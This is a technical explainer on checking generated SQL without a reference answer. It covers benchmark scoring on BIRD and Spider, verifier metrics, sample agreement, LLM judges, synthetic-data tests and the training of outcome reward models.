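# Checking generated SQL and code without a reference answer: outcome reward models and their limits

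## Why a generated query is hard to check without a reference answer

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the language that most relational databases use. A relational database keeps its data in tables, and its schema lists the tables, the columns in each, the type of each column, and the columns that link one table to another. A text-to-SQL system passes the question and the schema to a language model, called the generator, which writes a query. The database runs the query, and the person who asked sees the result, often a single number with perhaps a sentence around it. Many users rely on the system because they can't write SQL, so they can't check the query by reading it either.

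Some wrong queries fail with an error, and any system can catch those. The ones that matter run normally and return something plausible.

### Counting customers

Suppose a shop has a table named `orders`, with four rows for 2025:

| order_id | customer_id | order_date |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 2025-02-03 |
| 102 | 1 | 2025-06-18 |
| 103 | 2 | 2025-07-09 |
| 104 | 3 | 2025-11-21 |

Someone asks how many customers ordered in 2025. A generator might write either of these, each followed by the same filter on the year:

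- `SELECT COUNT(customer_id) FROM orders ...`
- `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders ...`

`COUNT(customer_id)` counts every row that has a customer number and returns 4. `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)` counts the different customer numbers and returns 3. The correct answer is 3 because customer 1 ordered twice. Both queries use real columns and the right year, and both return a plausible small whole number. A reader can spot the mistake by looking through four rows, but with forty thousand rows they couldn't tell from the number alone that it was wrong.

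Someone who reads the query in this example next to the question can see the mistake. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, describe a case that is harder to detect, to illustrate what they meet in practice. An organisation wants to know how many of its sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A reasonable query counts the rows whose location column names the state, and returns 2. The true answer is 213, because staff stopped filling in that column years ago and the state now appears only in the prefix of the site identifier. However carefully a checker examines the question, the schema and the query, it will miss the error unless someone has recorded this change where the checker can find it.

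### The task, and how benchmarks get round it

Write *q* for the question, *s* for the schema, *x* for the candidate query and *r* for the result it returns. Let *y* be 1 if *x* answers *q* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A verifier estimates

P(*y* = 1 | *q*, *s*, *x*)

or, where the system lets it use the output as well, P(*y* = 1 | *q*, *s*, *x*, *r*). Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSQL*, set the problem up in nearly this form and turn the estimate into a decision by accepting any query that reaches 0.50. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, allow a verifier to give either a yes or no or a grade from 1 to 5. Both groups rule out the same thing as an input, a known correct query. That is the meaning of "reference-free".

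Benchmarks have what the deployed system lacks. For every question a person has written a reference query *x\**, and the benchmark supplies a database *D* on which to run it. The usual test is execution match:

*y* = 1 if Exec(*x*, *D*) = Exec(*x\**, *D*), and 0 otherwise.

Execution accuracy is the share of questions on which a system's chosen query passes. If the reference for the customer question is the `DISTINCT` version, the plain count fails because it returns 4 instead of 3.

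Whether two outputs count as equal depends on how they are compared. BIRD, one of the two main benchmarks, compares them as sets, according to *ReToolSQL* (2026), so it ignores row order and repeated rows. Suppose the question had asked for a list of the customers instead of a count. If one query returned 1, 1, 2, 3 and another returned 1, 2, 3, both would pass because the sets are equal. Alrashed and colleagues keep the repeats, so only one of the two would match under their rule.

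The more basic weakness is that the test uses a single database. If order 102 were deleted from the table, each customer would have exactly one order, both counts would return 3, and the wrong query would pass. So would `SELECT 3`, which doesn't read the table. Alrashed and colleagues found this problem in the BIRD benchmark, where the reference query itself uses `COUNT(city)` to answer a question about the number of cities in Orange County, Virginia. It gives the right number because no city in that county appears twice. The same query would overcount for Loudoun County, which has 36 rows but only 16 different cities.

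Ideally, a checker would test semantic equivalence. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines two queries as semantically equivalent if they return the same result on every database with the given schema. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of queries. A program can try one small database after another until it finds one on which the queries return different results, but if they are equivalent, the search never ends.

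No program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they are equivalent, meaning that they return the same result on every database. SQL can express any first-order logic statement about a database's contents, such as "some customer has no orders". For any such statement, we can write a query that returns one row when the statement is true and nothing when it is false. If no database makes the statement true, this query is equivalent to one that always returns nothing; otherwise, the two differ. A program that could always decide equivalence could therefore also decide, for every statement, whether some finite database satisfies it, and the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can do that.

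Some equivalence provers handle a restricted portion of SQL, and bounded checkers cover databases up to a fixed size, but both need a reference query. In deployment, the candidate can only be compared with a sentence in English, which may have more than one reasonable reading. Even a perfect equivalence checker would not solve that problem.

So *y* can mean either that the query answers the question, which is what the user cares about, or that its result matches a reference on one database, which is what researchers can measure. Nearly every number in this field is based on the second meaning, called execution match. An outcome reward model also learns to predict execution match, because that is how its training candidates are labelled.

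### BIRD and Spider

Most of the evidence comes from two public benchmarks. The older one, Spider, contains 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries over 200 databases from 138 domains, according to *LIMIT* (2026). Its training and test databases don't overlap, so systems are tested on schemas that aren't in the training set. *DexterSQL* (2026) reports 7,000 training questions on 140 databases and 2,147 test questions on another 40. The remaining 20 databases, with 1,034 questions, form the development set ("dev"), which researchers use for most experiments.

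*A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* describes BIRD, a larger and messier benchmark with 12,751 question and query pairs over 95 databases, which total 33.4 GB and cover more than 37 professional domains. The database values keep their original untidy formats, and many questions come with a written hint, for example that a loan requires an account of the type 'OWNER'. The dev set has 1,534 questions on 11 databases. The organisers test submitted systems on a further 1,789 hidden questions.

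Generators' scores on BIRD in late 2026 depend a lot on which set and which rules are used. GPT-4 scored 54.89% on the hidden test in July 2023. The best leaderboard entry has since reached 82%, according to Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*, a company post of August 2026, against 92.96% for a group of data engineers and database students. In June, Google claimed first place with 80.04% for Gemini-SQL2. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* gives that figure, along with about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and about 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. BIRD has a separate track for single trained models, which excludes ensembles and re-rankers, according to Google Cloud. That is probably how 80.04% could lead one ranking while another had a higher top score.

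Thinking Machines also puts GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 in the "mid-80s", without naming the test set. It compares both models with its own on a corrected version of a BIRD subset, so the figure most likely comes from that set. Its model, ReViSQL-K2.6, scores 91.37% there with one query per question, and 92.97% when it writes 16 queries and takes one from the largest group that returns identical results. The company presents this as beating the human score. The comparison is loose because the human score comes from the original BIRD test, not the corrected questions.

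Scores on the dev set are lower. *LuthorSQL* (2026), a small model that writes its query in one pass, gets 68.03% on the hidden test and 59.39% on dev, a gap its developers could not explain. Its test score also falls from 77% on simple questions to 44% on challenging ones. Much of the work on verifiers uses dev, with generators that score well below the top of the leaderboard. Alrashed and colleagues used a generator that passes execution match on 58.74% of BIRD questions and 83.47% of Spider questions. Venkat and Anjali ran GPT-5.1 with a commercial product's prompt and got 54.2% on BIRD dev, though some of the failures are correct answers in a different form, such as names where the reference returns ID numbers.

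Spider has less room left for improvement. *LIMIT* lists three older systems, two of them built on GPT-4, that scored between 86.8% and 89.5% on its dev set. In Venkat and Anjali's study, GPT-5.1 got 92.6% right, but another model graded each answer against the reference instead of requiring a strict execution match. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) cite 90% for current leaderboards, but that figure is for Spider 2.0, a later and separate benchmark. They also estimate that more than a third of the reference answers in BIRD dev are wrong, so a difference of a point or two between systems on that set means very little.

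### Measuring a verifier

A verifier might score five queries between 0 and 1, giving the three correct ones 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the two wrong ones 0.8 and 0.3.

If the system accepts every query that scores 0.5 or higher, it accepts one of the two wrong queries, a false acceptance rate of 50%, and rejects one of the three correct ones, a false rejection rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 lowers the false acceptance rate to zero but raises the false rejection rate to 67%. Any verifier that outputs a score has this tradeoff, so a single pair of rates describes its performance at only one threshold.

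AUROC measures how well the scores rank queries, without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random correct query scores above a random wrong one. Here there are six such pairs, and the correct query scores higher in four of them (0.9 is above both wrong scores, while 0.7 and 0.4 are above only 0.3), so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5. Venkat and Anjali audited a hand-designed confidence score that was already part of a commercial system, and its AUROC on BIRD dev was 0.624.

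Calibration is how closely a verifier's scores match the fraction of queries that are correct. Suppose a verifier gives 0.8 to 100 queries, 60 of which are correct, and 0.3 to another 100, 30 of which are correct. The gap between score and accuracy is 0.2 for the first group and zero for the second. Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size, which here is 0.1. A verifier can rank well and still be badly calibrated. Halving all five scores in the earlier example leaves the AUROC at 0.67, but a threshold of 0.5 then rejects every query.

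These numbers alone aren't enough to judge how far to trust an accepted answer, because that also depends on how often the generator is right. For example, a hypothetical verifier might wrongly accept 50% of bad queries and wrongly reject 10% of good ones. If the generator is right 83.47% of the time, as in Alrashed and colleagues' Spider data, about 90% of accepted answers are correct. The same generator is right 58.74% of the time on BIRD, where about 72% of the answers accepted by the same verifier would be correct.

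### Three uses for the same score

A system can use a verifier to choose among several candidate queries for one question. Of the top 30 methods on the BIRD leaderboard, *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 that had disclosed their technical details, and seven of these include a selection step. Selection depends only on how the verifier ranks candidates for the same question. If it scores `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)` at 0.31 and `COUNT(customer_id)` at 0.30, the system returns the correct answer, 3. Selection cannot raise accuracy above Pass@N, the share of questions for which at least one of the N candidates is correct.

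AUROC can be misleading because researchers usually compute it over candidates from many questions at once, so a verifier can score well just by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. If it gave 0.9 to every candidate for an easy question and 0.2 to every candidate for a hard one, it would have a high AUROC but be useless for choosing between two candidates for the same question.

When a system has only one query to accept or reject, it has no other candidates to rank it against. A score of 0.31 for the correct count would probably lead the system to withhold a right answer. Scores therefore need to be calibrated so that they are comparable across questions and databases. The product that Venkat and Anjali audited shows the answer, shows it with a warning, or withholds it. With its original settings, it withheld 35.7% of the correct answers on BIRD dev. A false acceptance gives a wrong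 number to someone who may act on it, while a false rejection leads to a retry or a call to an analyst. The right threshold depends on how serious each mistake is for the organisation concerned.

Verifiers can also supply the reward when developers train a generator by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many queries and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Reference queries are often available at this stage, and the standard reward is execution match, which is 1 if the result agrees with the reference and 0 if not. A learned verifier could extend the reward to questions that nobody has annotated. Mistakes do more harm here than in the other two uses, because a wrong reward changes the generator itself. In a pilot run at Thinking Machines, 32.8% of the positive rewards under execution match went to queries that weren't equivalent to the reference. If the plain count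 is rewarded on a table where every customer has ordered once, the generator becomes more likely to write it for tables where some customers have ordered twice.

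## Checks that need no trained verifier

A system can check a query without training a verifier. It can run the query to see whether any rows come back, generate several queries and compare them, check the probability the generator assigned to the query, or have another language model judge it. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) tests all four methods on the same queries, which makes the results easy to compare.

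Richardson took 800 questions from eight BIRD databases and had GPT-4o-mini write eight queries for each question, with enough randomness that they could differ. The study scored the most frequent query for each question, and 45.1% of these were correct by execution match. The questions aren't a random sample of BIRD, because they come from the databases whose files Richardson already had, but the choice didn't depend on the model's output.

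| Check | What it needs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Query runs and returns rows | The database | 0.500 |
| Question resembles the tables and columns used | An embedding model | 0.553 |
| Samples agree by result | Eight samples and the database | 0.613 |
| Samples agree by structure | Eight samples | 0.619 |
| Log-probability of the query | The generator's token probabilities | 0.669 |
| Samples agree by text | Eight samples | 0.675 |
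| GPT-4o-mini as judge | One model call | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o as judge | One model call | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | One model call | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude combined | Two calls and some labelled questions | 0.822 |

Richardson's abstract gives a range of about 0.61 to 0.68 for all the checks that use no judge, but two of them score lower. One runs the query. The other measures how close the question is in meaning to the names of the tables and columns in the query. This second check scored 0.553, probably because GPT-4o-mini usually found the right tables and then got the calculation wrong. The model's accuracy was 48% on questions that need no join between tables and 45% on those that need three or more, but only 28% on questions that involve ratios, percentages or other arithmetic.

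### Running the query

A database returns an error if a query has a syntax mistake or names a column that doesn't exist, but the plain `COUNT(customer_id)` from the shop example runs without one. Richardson's check passes a query if it runs and returns rows. Its AUROC of 0.500 means right and wrong queries passed at about the same rate.

Richardson's choice of query probably makes this check look less useful than it is. A query that the generator writes repeatedly is unlikely to contain a slip, so most of the broken queries had already dropped out. The check helps more on unfiltered output. *DPC* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing among five candidates on 500 BIRD questions. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, a random choice was right 37.0% of the time, while execution filtering, which takes the first candidate that runs without an error, was right 44.4%. Filtering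 gained 4.2 points with GPT-5 and 1.6 with DeepSeek-V3.2.

How well an empty result predicts a wrong answer depends on the dataset. In two runs on BIRD, Venkat and Anjali found that answers with an empty final result were right only 6.5% and 3.2% of the time. They predicted that the same would hold on Spider, but 73% of the 37 empty answers there were right, so rejecting empty results would have discarded 27 correct answers to catch 10 wrong ones. They haven't established why, though the correct result may be empty for some Spider questions. Even a warning with no false alarms adds little to AUROC if it is rare. If a warning flagged 4% of Richardson's queries and every flagged query was wrong, its AUROC would be about 0.54.

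*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, describes execution as "direct, high-fidelity evidence of semantic correctness". That is hard to reconcile with Richardson's result if the system runs only one query. An error is strong evidence that the query is wrong, but running without an error is hardly any evidence that it is right.

### Agreement among samples

Suppose the generator writes eight queries for the customer question. Four are identical and use `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)`. Two others select the distinct customer IDs in a subquery and count the rows, which gives the same result. The last two use the plain count.

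Agreement by text is the share of samples in the largest group of identical queries, here 4 out of 8, or 0.5. Agreement by result requires running all eight queries. Six return 3 and two return 4, so the score is 0.75. Agreement by structure converts each query to a standard form before comparing, which should remove differences such as table aliases. The subquery version would probably still count as different.

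The same groups can also choose an answer. Majority voting takes a query from the largest group that returns the same result, so here the system would return 3, the right answer. Li and colleagues report how often voting picks a correct query from five candidates, in percent:

| Method | BIRD, Qwen 7B | BIRD, DeepSeek-V3.2 | BIRD, GPT-5 | Spider, Qwen 7B | Spider, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Spider, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
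| Random choice | 37.0 | 48.2 | 46.0 | 72.3 | 70.9 | 71.9 |
| Execution filtering | 44.4 | 49.8 | 50.2 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 72.4 |
| Majority voting | 46.4 | 51.2 | 49.4 | 76.5 | 71.6 | 72.2 |
| Pass@5 (ceiling) | 57.6 | 58.8 | 56.4 | 84.8 | 77.6 | 76.6 |

Voting always beat a random choice, but it beat execution filtering in only three of the six columns. Most of those differences are small, and one point on BIRD here is five questions. Voting fell short of the ceiling because, on 4 to 11% of questions depending on the column, it chose a wrong query when the generator had also written a correct one.

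Agreement by result did worse than agreement by text in Richardson's study, which is odd because two correct queries often look different. Richardson doesn't explain this. One possible reason is that a wrong query can accidentally return the same result as a different query, right or wrong. Venkat and Anjali got higher scores for agreement by result, using five samples from GPT-5.1. The method's AUROC was about 0.69 on BIRD under execution match, and between 0.72 and 0.74 when another model graded the answers. Their generator could look at the tables and run trial queries before it answered, and they counted two results as matching when the only difference was extra columns in one.

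One database usually supplies both the groups and the labels. If the plain count happens to give the right number there, it joins the majority group and execution match marks it correct, so the score and the label agree only because the database doesn't expose the error. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, measured this effect with 50 samples per question on a 508-question variant of Spider. They formed the groups and the labels independently, using either the benchmark's single database or a set of databases that other researchers had designed to tell queries apart. All 16 pairings of a score with a model looked better when the same databases supplied both. For the two models they checked further, grouping by the set instead of the single database improved AUROC by about nine points when the set also supplied the labels. When two SQL experts labelled the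 answers without seeing either verdict, the improvement was 7.0 points for one model and 1.5 for the other.

Agreement can mean how much the samples agree with each other or how many agree with the answer the system shows. Suppose four samples return 3 and one returns 4. A measure of overall spread has the same value whether the system shows the 3 or the 4. Venkat and Anjali point out this flaw in the product they audited, but it lowered AUROC by less than 0.02 because the system rarely showed an answer from outside a large group of matching samples.

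### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

Sampling several times helps when mistakes are random. But a generator that misreads a question tends to misread it the same way each time.

Suppose that on the customer question the generator writes the plain count with probability 0.7 and the correct `DISTINCT` version with probability 0.3. One sample is right 30% of the time, but a majority vote is right only 16% of the time with five samples and well under 1% of the time with 51. All five samples agree on the wrong count 17% of the time and on the right one 0.2% of the time, so when all five agree on this question, they are wrong about 99% of the time. Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of the generator's most likely answer, but doesn't help when that answer is wrong.

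Samples often agree on a wrong answer. Of the 73 wrong answers in Venkat and Anjali's Spider run, 40 had the support of at least four of the five samples, as did 107 of the 249 wrong answers in a BIRD run. Richardson found that agreement by text worked less well on simple questions (AUROC 0.638) than on those that involve arithmetic, subqueries, conditional logic or grouping (0.690). On the simple questions, GPT-4o-mini's samples often all agreed on a wrong answer. Agreement worked best on questions that need a nested subquery (0.804), because the samples visibly diverged when the generator had difficulty with them.

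Comparing answers with those of a model from another company can reveal some of these false agreements. Venkat and Anjali asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 each Spider question once. Its result differed from GPT-5.1's on 28% of the questions, and on those GPT-5.1 was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 92.6% overall. Using the comparison to break ties among answers with equal agreement raised AUROC from 0.749 to 0.800. Some gain remained under execution match. The method requires the system to answer every question a second time.

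Different models can still make the same mistake. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) describe a system that builds test questions about a table of telecom customers. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each write a query, and the system accepts the result when at least two of them return the same rows. Disputed questions go to debate. From human labels on a random sample of 200 questions that passed this process, they estimate that about 9% are still wrong.

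### How probable the query was

A language model writes a query one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one, and gives each possible next token a probability. The usual score is the average log-probability of the tokens in the query:

(1/*T*) Σ log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *q*, *s*)

Here *T* is the number of tokens. The score costs nothing extra if the provider exposes these probabilities, but some, such as Anthropic, do not. In Richardson's study, the score's AUROC was 0.669, not significantly different from that of agreement by text.

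Averaging token probabilities can hide the one choice that matters. In a 20-token query, the generator might give 19 tokens a probability of 0.99 each, with only one real decision, whether to write `DISTINCT`. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.97 if the generator made that choice with probability 0.7, and 0.93 if the probability was 0.3. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* recommends combining the token probabilities in a way that accounts for SQL syntax, at least where running the query would be too slow.

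Log-probability also has the same weakness as agreement, since a generator that reliably makes a mistake gives that mistake a high probability. Richardson says log-probability helped identify unanimous errors in earlier tests on single tables, but this advantage disappeared on BIRD. According to *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), however, Ramachandran and Sarawagi found in 2024 that a simple rescaling of these probabilities beat prompts that asked the model to check itself.

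### Asking an LLM judge

Richardson's judge models receive the schema, the question, BIRD's written hint and the query, but not the query's result. The prompt tells each one to act as a strict SQL reviewer and check the tables, columns, conditions and aggregation. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o must answer YES or NO, and the score comes from the probabilities of those two words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a number from 0 to 100 instead.

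All three judges beat agreement by text, though GPT-4o-mini did so only narrowly (the 95% interval for its advantage runs from 0.004 to 0.090). The scores from GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of only 0.43, so the two often made different mistakes. A logistic regression that combines their scores reached 0.822, the best result in the study, but it needs a little training on questions with known answers. That training also made the combined scores well calibrated, which neither judge's scores were alone.

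The figure of 0.770 for GPT-4o probably overstates its performance as well. Richardson computed AUROC separately for each database and averaged the results, which gave 0.710. Part of the 0.770 must therefore come from telling easy databases from hard ones.

The judges worked best where the generator made the most mistakes. On questions with arithmetic, GPT-4o scored 0.813, against 0.716 for agreement by text. The one exception was `GROUP BY`, which SQL uses to compute a separate total for each category, such as a customer or month. On the 69 questions whose reference query uses it, GPT-4o scored 0.609 and agreement scored 0.651. This difference could be chance, because only about 20 of the 69 generated queries were correct and Richardson gives no interval. But GPT-4o could also plausibly miss grouping errors, since a query that groups by customer name instead of customer number looks correct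 even though it merges customers who share a name.

Richardson repeated the comparison on 490 Spider questions that involve several tables, where 62.0% of GPT-4o-mini's queries were correct. Agreement by text scored 0.618 and GPT-4o scored 0.712. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.669 as a judge, which wasn't a statistically clear improvement.

Asking the generator to correct itself helped much less. GPT-4o-mini reviewed each of its BIRD queries, revised it if necessary and stated its confidence. Accuracy rose from 45.1% to 46.8%, and the stated confidence was at least 90% for 99% of the revised queries.

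These results may depend on how strong the judge is relative to the generator. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged queries from GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model. When Richardson had GPT-4o-mini judge queries from a stronger generator, GPT-4.1-mini, the judge's AUROC was only 0.677, compared with 0.641 for agreement. Richardson concludes that the judge should be at least as strong as the generator. A company that already generates its queries with the best model it can afford can't use a stronger one as the judge.

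### Newer judges

None of Richardson's judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, and newer results only partly agree with the study. Venkat and Anjali had GPT-5.1 judge answers that GPT-5.1 had written. On two BIRD runs, the judge's AUROC was 0.715 and 0.689, compared with 0.721 and 0.739 for agreement among five samples. On Spider, the judge scored higher, at 0.805 against 0.749.

The labels for those figures came from another OpenAI model, which may share some of the judge's biases. When the labels came from execution match instead, the judge did worse than agreement on all three runs. An unweighted average of the judge's score and agreement beat either one alone under the model's labels, and beat agreement by a smaller margin under execution match. Richardson found no such benefit from combining GPT-4o with agreement (0.754, against 0.770 for GPT-4o alone). The most likely reason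 for the difference is that Richardson's better judges were much stronger than the generator, although the two studies also use different prompts and labels.

The wording of the task also matters. The product that Venkat and Anjali audited already had a GPT-5 mini judge, which listed the parts of the question an answer covered and any faults it found. Used as a measure of correctness, that list scored only 0.578 to 0.625.

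Liu, Wu and Fang compared four judges with human labels on their telecom questions. They report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. On the 200 random questions, kappa was 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.67 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.94 for the open model Qwen3.6-27B and 0.93 for Claude Opus 4.7. These results look much better than any in Richardson's study, but the questions concern a single table and had already passed the vote among three models. On a harder set of 234, mostly queries that the old judge had rejected, kappa fell to about 0.7 for the two best models and to 0.04 for GPT-4o-mini.

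GPT-4o-mini, which had been the judge in the live system, rejected 77% of the correct queries on the harder set. About two thirds of its false alarms came from misreading letter codes, such as E and z, in the first ten rows of the query's result, which the prompt included. The codes are valid in that table, but the judge rejected queries for returning invalid grades. Removing the rows from the prompt raised kappa to 0.37, but the judge then accepted 60% of the wrong queries. GPT-5.4-mini got slightly worse without the rows. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends adding the result to the prompt, which seems right only for a judge that can interpret the result.

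Results also conflict on whether the schema helps a judge. Removing it lowered GPT-5.4-mini's kappa by 0.20. In Richardson's study, a judge did just as well without it (0.692 with only the question and the query, 0.688 with the schema added), and only BIRD's hint helped, raising the score to 0.724. The telecom table stores true and false as text and data usage in bytes, so a judge there can't guess the right query from column names alone.

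Combining judges helps only when they are of similar quality. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini disagreed on 154 of the 234 harder questions, and GPT-5.4-mini was right on 142 of those. Rules that combined the two, including accepting a query only when neither judge rejected it, lowered kappa from 0.63 to 0.57 or less. A majority vote among the three stronger judges reached 0.73, barely above Qwen's 0.72. The best practical result, 0.79, came from having a person check the 10% of questions on which those three disagreed.

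### Translating the query back into a question

A judge that is given both the question and the query can easily mistake what the SQL is supposed to do for what it does. Alrashed and colleagues tested a method in which one model call gets only the query and the schema, and writes the question that the query would answer. A second call compares this question with the original and grades the match from 1 to 5. The system accepts the query if the grade is 4 or higher.

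For the plain count, the first call might return "How many orders in 2025 have a customer number?" The user asked how many customers ordered, so the mismatch is easy to see. But the first call could also return "How many customers placed orders in 2025?", a natural guess at the query's purpose. That question matches the user's, so the wrong query passes.

### Running the query on an invented database

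Alrashed and colleagues' other method, synthetic execution, works like a unit test. A model invents a very small database that fits the schema, along with the correct answer to the question for that data. The system runs the query on this database and accepts it only if it returns the expected answer.

For the customer question, the invented table might hold three orders, two from customer 7 and one from customer 9. The expected answer is 2, but the plain count returns 3, so the system rejects that query. The check depends on counting customers in three rows being easier for the model than writing correct SQL. The model can start from an answer and build data to match, or start from the data and work out the answer. Starting from the answer caught slightly more errors.

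Invented data is often a better test than the real database. The real database may be too large for the model to read, and a random sample of it may contain no rows relevant to the question. Invented data can also deliberately include duplicates, missing values and empty tables. But the test misses any mistake that doesn't affect the result on the invented rows.

All the tests used Gemini 2.5 Pro, on queries for BIRD, Spider and KaggleDBQA, a smaller benchmark. In direct critique, an ordinary LLM judge answers yes or no.

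| Method | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 0.775 | 0.062 | 8 seconds |
| Back-translation | 0.658 | 0.158 | 41 seconds |
| Synthetic execution | 0.595 | 0.169 | 51 seconds |
| All three must accept | 0.364 | 0.326 | About 100 seconds in sequence |

The time in the last row is the sum of the other three. Direct critique accepts more than three quarters of wrong queries. Synthetic execution is the strictest single method, but it still accepts most wrong queries.

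According to the abstract, the approach flags 64% of errors. That figure comes from the last row, where a query must pass all three checks, a rule that also rejects about a third of the correct queries. If passing one check is enough, only 1.2% of correct queries are rejected, but 91.4% of wrong ones pass.

Combining the methods works fairly well because synthetic execution makes different mistakes from the other two. If back-translation and synthetic execution erred independently, both would accept a wrong query 39% of the time (0.658 × 0.595), and the measured figure is 40%. Direct critique and back-translation overlap more, at 60% measured against the 51% expected if they were independent. This makes sense because both rely on a model's reading of the SQL, while synthetic execution runs it.

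On BIRD alone, filtering queries by synthetic execution improves accuracy only slightly. The generator is right 58.74% of the time, and the check has a false acceptance rate of 0.567 and a false rejection rate of 0.286. Out of 1,000 generated queries, about 587 are correct and 413 are wrong. The check accepts 419 of the correct ones and 234 of the wrong ones, so an accepted query is right about 64% of the time, an improvement of about five points. The check also rejects about a third of all the queries, and nearly half of those it rejects are correct.

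The calculation is approximate because the false rejection rate includes rejected reference queries, many of which turned out to be wrong. After checking a sample by hand, Alrashed and colleagues estimated that synthetic execution actually rejects about 4% of correct queries and accepts about 41% of incorrect ones across the three benchmarks.

Some of its remaining mistakes come from the invented data. For a question about the average height of a group of superheroes, the model filled in missing heights as −1, which made the average wrong. In other cases, the expected answer contained an ID number where the query returned a name, or included unrequested columns.

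Neither method would catch the error in the site example from Venkat and Anjali, where staff had stopped filling in the location column. The back-translation would read correctly. A model that invents a table from the schema would fill in the column as its name suggests, so the query would pass on the invented table but fail on the real data.

### Comparing two queries with a Python program

Li and colleagues' own method, DPC, also uses an invented database, but to choose between two candidates. Like majority voting, it first runs all the candidates on the real database and groups them by result. It then takes one query from each of the two largest groups. In the shop example, these might be a plain count that returns 4 and a distinct count that returns 3.

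A model cuts the schema down to the tables and columns that the two queries need. It then invents rows, retrying up to a fixed limit, until the two queries return different results on them. Synthetic execution doesn't have this step. Its data generator never sees the query, so its test can easily miss the relevant difference. Next, the model writes a Python program that answers the original question on the invented rows. The system runs the program and picks the query whose result is closer to the program's, ignoring differences in row order and number format.

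DPC relies on models being better at Python than at SQL, and on written-out steps giving a partly independent answer. It was the best selection method in all six of Li and colleagues' comparisons. On BIRD, it scored 47.6% against 46.4% for majority voting with Qwen, 53.4% against 51.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2, and 51.2% against 49.4% with GPT-5. On Spider, it beat majority voting by 1.0 to 1.6 points.

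These gains are small, at most 11 of the 500 BIRD questions. With Qwen, DPC picked the right query in 21.4% of the cases where the majority was wrong and overturned the majority in 3.0% of the cases where it was right. Judging by the other figures, the 21.4% must refer to the roughly 56 questions where a correct candidate existed but lost the vote, so DPC recovered about a dozen questions and lost about seven. DPC took 4.2 seconds per question to choose a query, compared with 0.8 for voting.

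The Python program contributes less than one would expect from the description of the method. Without it, accuracy with Qwen fell by 0.6 points, or three questions. Removing the model that invents the distinguishing data lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. These differences involve too few questions to rank the parts with any confidence. The program also may not be an independent check, because the same model writes both the SQL and the Python. If it takes "customers who ordered" to mean orders, both will count the same rows.

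DPC also returns one of its two queries even when both are wrong. It can't distinguish between queries that give the same result on the real database, because it groups them together before it generates any synthetic data.

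## How an outcome reward model is trained on executed candidates

The judges in the previous section were general language models that nobody had trained to recognise wrong SQL. Benchmarks make such training possible because every training question comes with a reference query and a database. A developer can generate many candidate queries for each question, run them, and record which ones return the same result as the reference. A model trained on those records can score candidates for new questions that have no reference. This is an outcome reward model (ORM), and its training labels depend only on the finished answer. A process reward model scores each intermediate step instead, so someone has to label the steps.

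### From arithmetic problems to SQL

The method began with school arithmetic problems in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on 7,500 problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They then sampled 100 solutions to each problem from this model and marked each solution right or wrong by its final number alone. They trained a second GPT-3 model on these roughly 750,000 labelled solutions to predict the probability that a solution is correct. For a new problem, the system generates 100 solutions and returns the one with the highest score. This improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger, but it didn't help when the training set was small. Cobbe and colleagues call the second model a verifier, while *V-STaR* (2024) uses the name outcome-supervised reward model.

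Cobbe and colleagues point out a flaw in marking solutions by the final number. A solution with two mistakes that cancel out gets the same label as a sound one.

Some of their other findings also matter for SQL. They stopped training the generator after two passes over the problems because further training made its solutions too alike, and a verifier needs varied solutions to learn from. The verifier improved when it also had to predict the text of the solutions, as an ordinary language model does. It also eventually did better when it estimated the chance of success after every token instead of only after the last one, even though every token in a solution had the same label. The version with a single estimate soon began to overfit, learning the training examples themselves instead of patterns that carry over to new ones.

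Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the two models separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier often used "relatively coarse heuristics" to tell a generator's good solutions from its bad ones, rather than checking them thoroughly.

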